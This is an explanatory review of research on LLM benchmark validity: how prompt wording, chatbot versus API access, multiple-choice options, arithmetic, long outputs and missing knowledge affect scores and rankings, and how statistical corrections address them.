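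Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found that changing the prompt had almost no effect on accuracy. Ku gave eight reasoning models, which think at length before they answer, 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One prompt simply asked the question, another told the model to act as an expert instructor and follow set steps, and a third asked for only the letter of the answer. No model's accuracy differed significantly between prompts. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% with the three prompts.

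A lack of significance doesn't prove that scores are equal, so Ku also tested whether the data ruled out differences of more than two points. The data did so for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 in every comparison, but both models scored close to 100%, which left little room for variation. The two small models scored about 60%, so their scores had room to vary. Their averages moved by at most 1.5 points, but the data were too noisy to rule out differences of more than two points. On a separate test of only 77 questions, one of the small models had ranged from 53.2% to 70.1% across the same prompts. That 17-point difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared on the larger set.

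The two studies are compatible because Ku compared three tidy prompts, while Romanou and colleagues looked for the worst of many variants, some of them deliberately messy. In Ku's study, GPT-5 could also reason at length, which may have helped. In Brittlebench, however, written reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly: three kinds of word changes lowered its score by an average of 2.4 points with reasoning and 2.8 without.

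### Rankings and single answers

A small change in score can alter a ranking if the models' scores are close. In Brittlebench, a single type of change altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting even one swap between neighbours. Without worked examples in the prompt, the rank correlations ranged from 0.63, for some stray characters, to 0.91, for milder changes.

Rankings of many models can stay nearly the same when the questions themselves are reworded. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, reworded the questions in six benchmarks and compared 18 to 21 models on each. They ranked the models by accuracy on the original wording and again by average accuracy over all wordings. Kendall's τ between the two rankings, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.90 to 0.99.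 At 0.90, about 95% of pairs keep their order.

Answers to individual questions changed much more often. Faghih and colleagues define the accessibility of a question as the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly. For the median model, 55% of questions on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, were answered correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others. The figure was 37% on MMLU and 20–24% on two maths benchmarks and one tool-use benchmark. Random variation explains only part of this. In a separate test with random sampling, Qwen3-8B's answers on TruthfulQA differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed.

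Two models with the same average can therefore behave quite differently. If A is a question's accessibility, the chances of success over five random wordings are:

at least one success = 1 − (1 − A)⁵

five successes = A⁵

Averaging these over all questions gives two scores, Access@5 and Reliable@5. On MMLU, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B had almost the same mean accessibility, but LLaMA-3 was 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5. LLaMA-3 is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer would go unnoticed, while LLaMA-3.1 is better if users can check the answer and ask again.

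Romanou and colleagues measure the same instability by splitting the variance in correctness into a part due to differences between items and a part due to the prompt. The prompt accounts for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models. Its share can be this large even when most answers never change. Suppose a model always solves nine of ten items and solves the tenth under half of the prompts. Its accuracy is 95%, so the total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The prompt contributes 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, or 53%. The measured share is an upper bound, because each prompt ran only once and random variation counts towards it.

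### The same prompt in an API and in a chatbot

Chatbots add hidden instructions to the evaluator's prompt, but most benchmarks are run through an API, the connection software uses to send requests to a model. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts through the API and the chatbot interfaces to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using items from nine benchmarks. They ran each prompt five times in a fresh chat, with personalisation off and web search disabled or, for Gemini, forbidden in the prompt.

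Accuracy was on average 3.4 points lower in the chatbots than through the API, and repeated runs agreed 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API. The rank correlation between API and chatbot scores averaged 0.52. It was 0.11 on MMLU, where all the systems scored about 92–96% through the API, but 0.96 on a knowledge test where they ranged from about 12% to 63%. An API ranking can therefore identify much stronger chatbots, but it is little help in ranking close competitors.

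Hidden instructions don't seem to be the main cause of the accuracy gap between chatbots and APIs. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of these instructions to the API requests, repeated runs became about as inconsistent as in the chatbots, but the average accuracy gap, ignoring direction, only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. The circulated texts may be incomplete or out of date, and the team couldn't confirm that providers run exactly the same model in the chatbot and the API. The gap still matters to anyone choosing a chatbot by its API score, but not all of it can be attributed to the prompt.

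### Testing with several prompts

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, proposed testing every model with many instruction templates and summarising the scores according to the purpose of the evaluation. They tested 20 models, all now old, on 39 tasks, mostly with well over a hundred paraphrased templates per task. On a rhyming task, Falcon and Vicuna tied for first place with 74% under their best templates, but averaged 17% and 15% across templates. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend reporting the mean for developers presenting a new model and the maximum for those building an application around one fixed template. Where users write their own prompts, the lowest score matters too.

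An invented example shows how the choice can decide the winner:

| Model | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 | Mean | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 60% | 70% | 66% | 72% | 60% | **92%** |
| B | 74% | 73% | 75% | 74% | 74% | **73%** | 75% |
| C | 84% | 68% | 82% | 78% | **78%** | 68% | 84% |

A company that controls the template should choose model A with template 1, after checking that the 92% score holds on new items, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly luck. Model B suits a service that must work acceptably however people phrase their requests. Model C has the highest mean, which is the fairest summary for a general claim about ability. A benchmark that happened to use only template 2 would have ranked B first.

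Running every template on every item is expensive, but it isn't necessary. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, test each template on a small, balanced selection of items and estimate the missing results with a statistical model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

Here θ describes how well the template works for the model, and β describes how difficult the item is. Averaging the observed and estimated results gives a score for every template. On MMLU, this method accurately recovered the distribution of scores over 100 templates using as much compute as two ordinary runs. Polo and colleagues suggest reporting the median for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile for users without that skill.

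The number of templates needed depends on how much scores vary between them. If templates are a random sample and their scores have standard deviation s, the mean of n templates has a standard error of s/√n. Gemma-2's scores had a standard deviation of 28 points under log-likelihood scoring, so even twelve templates leave a standard error of about eight points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was half a point, so one template is nearly enough. Hua and colleagues report that twelve templates gave much the same results on ARC-Challenge as over 100. Faghih and colleagues tried two wordings on half the items, which takes no more computation than an ordinary run. On five of their six benchmarks, this estimated the mean over all wordings about as precisely as an ordinary run measures accuracy.

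These savings apply mainly to the mean. Polo and colleagues could estimate the median from 200 responses but usually needed more for the extremes. The minimum also keeps falling as the evaluator adds templates, so a worst-case score means little unless the evaluator reports how many templates they used and how they chose them.

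## How unrelated skills enter scores and how to correct for them

Besides handling the format and wording, a model needs any other skills a task involves. A word problem requires arithmetic as well as reasoning, and a puzzle may require hundreds of steps without an error. These demands lower scores. Multiple-choice tests can instead raise them, because a model can sometimes identify the right option without understanding the question.

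### Choosing among options

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, to find out how much the options alone reveal the correct answer. If a benchmark had no separate training questions, they trained the model on half of the test and measured its accuracy on the other half.

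| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question instead of four. The extra wrong options should make guessing less useful, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote them, and they seem easy to spot. If the trained model recognised some answers and guessed blindly on the rest, it recognised (0.39 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 19% of the answers on MMLU and (0.41 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 34% on MMLU-Pro.

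Shortcuts may inflate ordinary scores by less than this. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that sees the question may not use such clues at all.

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions. In their method, answer matching, the tested model writes a free-form answer and an LLM judge compares it with the reference answer. This comparison is easy because the judge doesn't need to be able to solve the question.

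They tested the method on hard problems from MATH, where a program can grade free-form answers reliably. They measured agreement with the program using Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 as a matcher. DeepSeek-V3, about 400 times larger, reached 0.98 when given the reference answer but only 0.72 without it. A multiple-choice version of the same problems reached 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the tested model picked the right option but gave a wrong free-form answer.

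Two of the researchers hand-graded responses to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA. Recent models used as matchers agreed with the two graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. This shows that the matchers compare answers accurately, but it can't reveal errors in the reference answers, because the graders relied on them too.

Answer matching also changed the rankings of 17 models that are now old. GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were among those that rose, while WizardLM 2 and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fell. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond dropped by over 20%, but shortcuts probably don't explain the whole drop. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models often work out an answer first and try again if it matches none of the options, so the options also help a model notice its mistakes. A model that eliminates wrong options because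 it knows the subject is arguably showing the ability being tested.

The method suits only questions that have a single correct answer and are clear without their options. Keeping only such questions removed more than half of the items, and few questions on law, psychology and history remained in MMLU-Pro. This made the test narrower, which is the other fault Messick warned about. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether the matcher could wrongly mark a model's response as correct when it was vague or gave several answers at once.

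### Arithmetic and reading in GSM8K

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K to show how to check whether a lack of unrelated skills lowers scores on a benchmark. GSM8K's developers say its problems are difficult because they require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. The problems also require arithmetic, so the developers gave their own model a calculator. If other evaluators don't provide one, their scores aren't comparable with the developers' scores.

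Bean and colleagues suggest designing the benchmark so that the model can answer with a mathematical expression. Suppose a problem asks how many pencils are usable if a school orders 23 boxes of 48 and 17 pencils arrive broken. The model would answer "23 × 48 − 17", and the scoring program would calculate the result, 1,087. A model that sets up the problem correctly but multiplies badly would then get full credit.

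This removes most of the arithmetic but none of the reading. It also adds a small format requirement, which could itself lower scores. Some problems still need an intermediate calculation, for example if a discount applies only to orders above a certain total.

Current models solve nearly all of GSM8K, so arithmetic slips now matter more in harder tests. In 2024, Hu and Frank used the term "auxiliary task demands" for skills that a test requires but isn't meant to measure. They found that these demands hide more of the ability of small models than of large ones, so correcting for them would raise small models' scores the most.

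### Long answers and "The Illusion of Thinking"

In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether models' failures in a well-known experiment showed an inability to reason or only trouble with long answers. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that can be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

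The models had to list every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero as Shojaee and colleagues added disks. The same happened with the other puzzles, and the team concluded that the models lacked generalizable reasoning beyond a certain complexity.

Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but models scored zero for failing to solve it. Lawsen also argued that models could give the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi but cut their answers short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, although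 Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and the longest Tower of Hanoi puzzles from a revised version of their paper, but they kept their conclusion. Their best evidence is that with ten disks, the first wrong move typically came within about the first 100 of the 1,023 moves, long before the model could run out of output space. They also replied that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model may write one from memory.

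Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, found some support for both sides. In Tower of Hanoi, Gemini 2.5 Pro still struggled from about eight disks when they asked for only a few moves at a time. However, each request began mid-puzzle, so the model had to work out how to continue from an unfamiliar position. In River Crossing, it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes up to 200 moves. It also had little trouble with two-person boats, whereas the models in the original study had mostly failed with three pairs and a two-person boat. That puzzle takes only 11 moves, so length can't explain their failure, which was a weakness of those particular models.

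The deeper disagreement is about whether reasoning includes carrying out a known plan. Shojaee and colleagues found that models failed at about the same point even when the prompt contained the algorithm, and they counted this as a failure to follow logical steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, called it a failure of execution and tested execution by itself. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then told them which words' numbers to add to a running total. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but more than half of its runs contained an error within 15 steps. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

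Simple arithmetic shows why long tasks can make accuracy seem to collapse. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, then:

P(no errors in n steps) = pⁿ

The eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 255 moves. If errors were independent, a model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve the puzzle 8% of the time, and one that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve it 77% of the time. But errors are not independent in practice. Sinha and colleagues found that models without written reasoning made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones.

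*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) tested three reasoning models on the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, giving them a rule that determines each move from its number. Accuracy still fell as the required list of moves grew longer, and the fall closely matched a formula for small errors that build up until they change the output. The match doesn't prove that errors build up this way, but it shows that the results can be explained without a sudden breakdown of reasoning. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the work into small pieces and completes the more than one million steps needed for 20 disks.

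The original experiment is therefore good evidence that the models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out hundreds of dependent steps, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't reason, unless reasoning includes this kind of reliability.

Later tests have had part of the same problem. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave six models nine kinds of puzzle and rejected any answer with a syntax error. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests. But most models failed Sudoku even at the easiest level, where the answer had to be a string of 81 characters. Utsho and colleagues attribute the failures to fragile reasoning, but a model that solved the grid and left out one character would also have failed. Asking for the same grids row by row would help show which explanation is right.

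### Correcting for missing knowledge

If a benchmark requires facts that it isn't meant to test, Bean and colleagues recommend testing models on those facts separately and adjusting the scores. The simplest adjustment is to count only the items for which a model knows the facts. In this invented example, two models take a reasoning test with 200 items:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Items for which it knows the facts | 150 | 190 |
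| Solved among these | 120 | 133 |
| Solved among the others | 6 | 1 |
| Raw score | 63% | 67% |
| Score where it knows the facts | **80%** | **70%** |

The correction reverses the ranking, so model A seems to reason better and to have lost points because it recalls fewer facts. But the two corrected scores are based on different items. Model A may recall the facts mainly for easy items, while model B's score also includes hard ones.

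Suppose model B knows the facts for the same 150 items as model A and for 40 more. If it solves 123 of the 150 shared items and only 10 of the other 40, its total is still 133. Its score on the shared items is 82%, slightly better than model A's 80%. With other splits of the same total, model B could score anywhere from 62% to 89% on the shared items.

Comparing the models only on items where both know the facts solves this problem but discards data. The shared set shrinks with every model added and may end up containing mostly easy items about common knowledge. A difficulty model can use more of the data. The equation that Polo and colleagues used for prompt templates would also work here if each model were scored only on items where it knows the facts. θ would be the model's reasoning ability, and β would again be the item's difficulty.

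Items given to several models put all the item difficulties on one scale, so a model gets more credit for solving a hard item than an easy one. This works only if the models share enough items and if the items that are hard for one model are also hard for the others.

Both methods also depend on the knowledge test. Model A solved six items even though the test indicated that it lacked the necessary facts. It may have guessed or found another way to solve them, or the test may have missed knowledge it had. Another option is to put the necessary facts in the prompt, as Sinha and colleagues did with their dictionary. All models can then attempt all 200 items. But the prompt also reveals which facts are relevant, and working that out may be part of the reasoning the benchmark is meant to measure.

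### Separating skills statistically

Latent factor models try to infer separate abilities from the scores of many models on many benchmarks. Kearns gives the basic equation:

x = Lf + e

For one language model, x is the list of its benchmark scores, f is a shorter list of its underlying abilities, or factors, and e is the error. The table L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each score depends on each ability. A mathematics benchmark might have a loading of 0.6 on reasoning and 0.3 on reading. Researchers estimate the loadings from the correlations between scores. Two benchmarks meant to test reasoning should load on the same factor (convergent validity), and a benchmark meant to test something else should load less on that factor (discriminant validity).

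This can distinguish abilities only if they vary separately across models. If every model that reads well also reasons well, the scores can't show which ability a benchmark needs. Differences in model size make the abilities harder to distinguish because increasing size improves most of them together. Kearns describes an analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac in which one general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, and size explained a quarter of the variation in that factor. In Kearns's own statistical model, size affects the abilities and the abilities affect the scores. This model predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an earlier method based on model size.

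Factor models also don't show what each factor represents, so a researcher has to decide whether one reflects reasoning or, say, skill with a shared answer format. The equation is compensatory: it adds abilities together, so strength in one can offset weakness in another. It therefore describes strict formats poorly, since good reasoning can't make up for an answer in the wrong format.

Rating the demands of each item gives a more detailed picture of a single benchmark. For GSM8K, Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much reading and how much reasoning each problem needs, much as Zhou and colleagues did in their 2025 work on general scales for AI evaluation. Suppose a model solves 95% of the problems with short texts and few steps, 94% of those with long texts and few steps, and 70% of those with short texts and many steps. Its failures then have little to do with reading.

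The comparison requires problems of all these kinds. If nearly all problems with many steps also have long texts, the developers can't use the ratings to separate the two demands and need to write new problems. The ratings may also reflect what people find hard. For example, counting the letters in a word is easy for a person but may be harder for a language model than the rating indicates, because the model receives text as tokens.

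### When a confounder belongs to the phenomenon

All of these corrections require deciding which skills are irrelevant, and that decision depends on the purpose of the test. Producing valid JSON is a confounder in a mathematics test but part of the intended ability in a test of tool use. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark of "agentic capabilities" whose definition includes producing structured output. Correcting its scores for format errors would remove part of what the benchmark is meant to measure.

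The same disagreement arises over tools. Bean and colleagues want to take arithmetic out of GSM8K, while Shojaee and colleagues don't let models solve puzzles by writing programs. Shojaee and colleagues compare their rule to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher is testing their understanding and already knows the answer. Both choices make sense, because GSM8K is meant to test how a model sets up a problem and the puzzles are meant to test whether it can work through one.

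Removing other skills can also make a test less realistic. Sinha and colleagues' running total isolates execution very well, but people don't need a language model to add up numbers attached to words. Someone who wanted to solve a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle would ask for a program, as Lawsen did. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. One of their examples is writing a database query, which requires understanding the question, knowing the database's structure and getting the syntax right. A company that wants to use a model for this needs to know how often the whole query works.

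Developers can report that overall score along with scores for the component skills, which Bean and colleagues recommend measuring separately. For tool use, they could report the share of calls that work, the share with valid syntax, and the share of valid calls that are correct. The last figure requires the same caution as the correction for missing knowledge. If a model produces valid syntax mainly on easy requests, that figure will overstate how well it chooses the right action.
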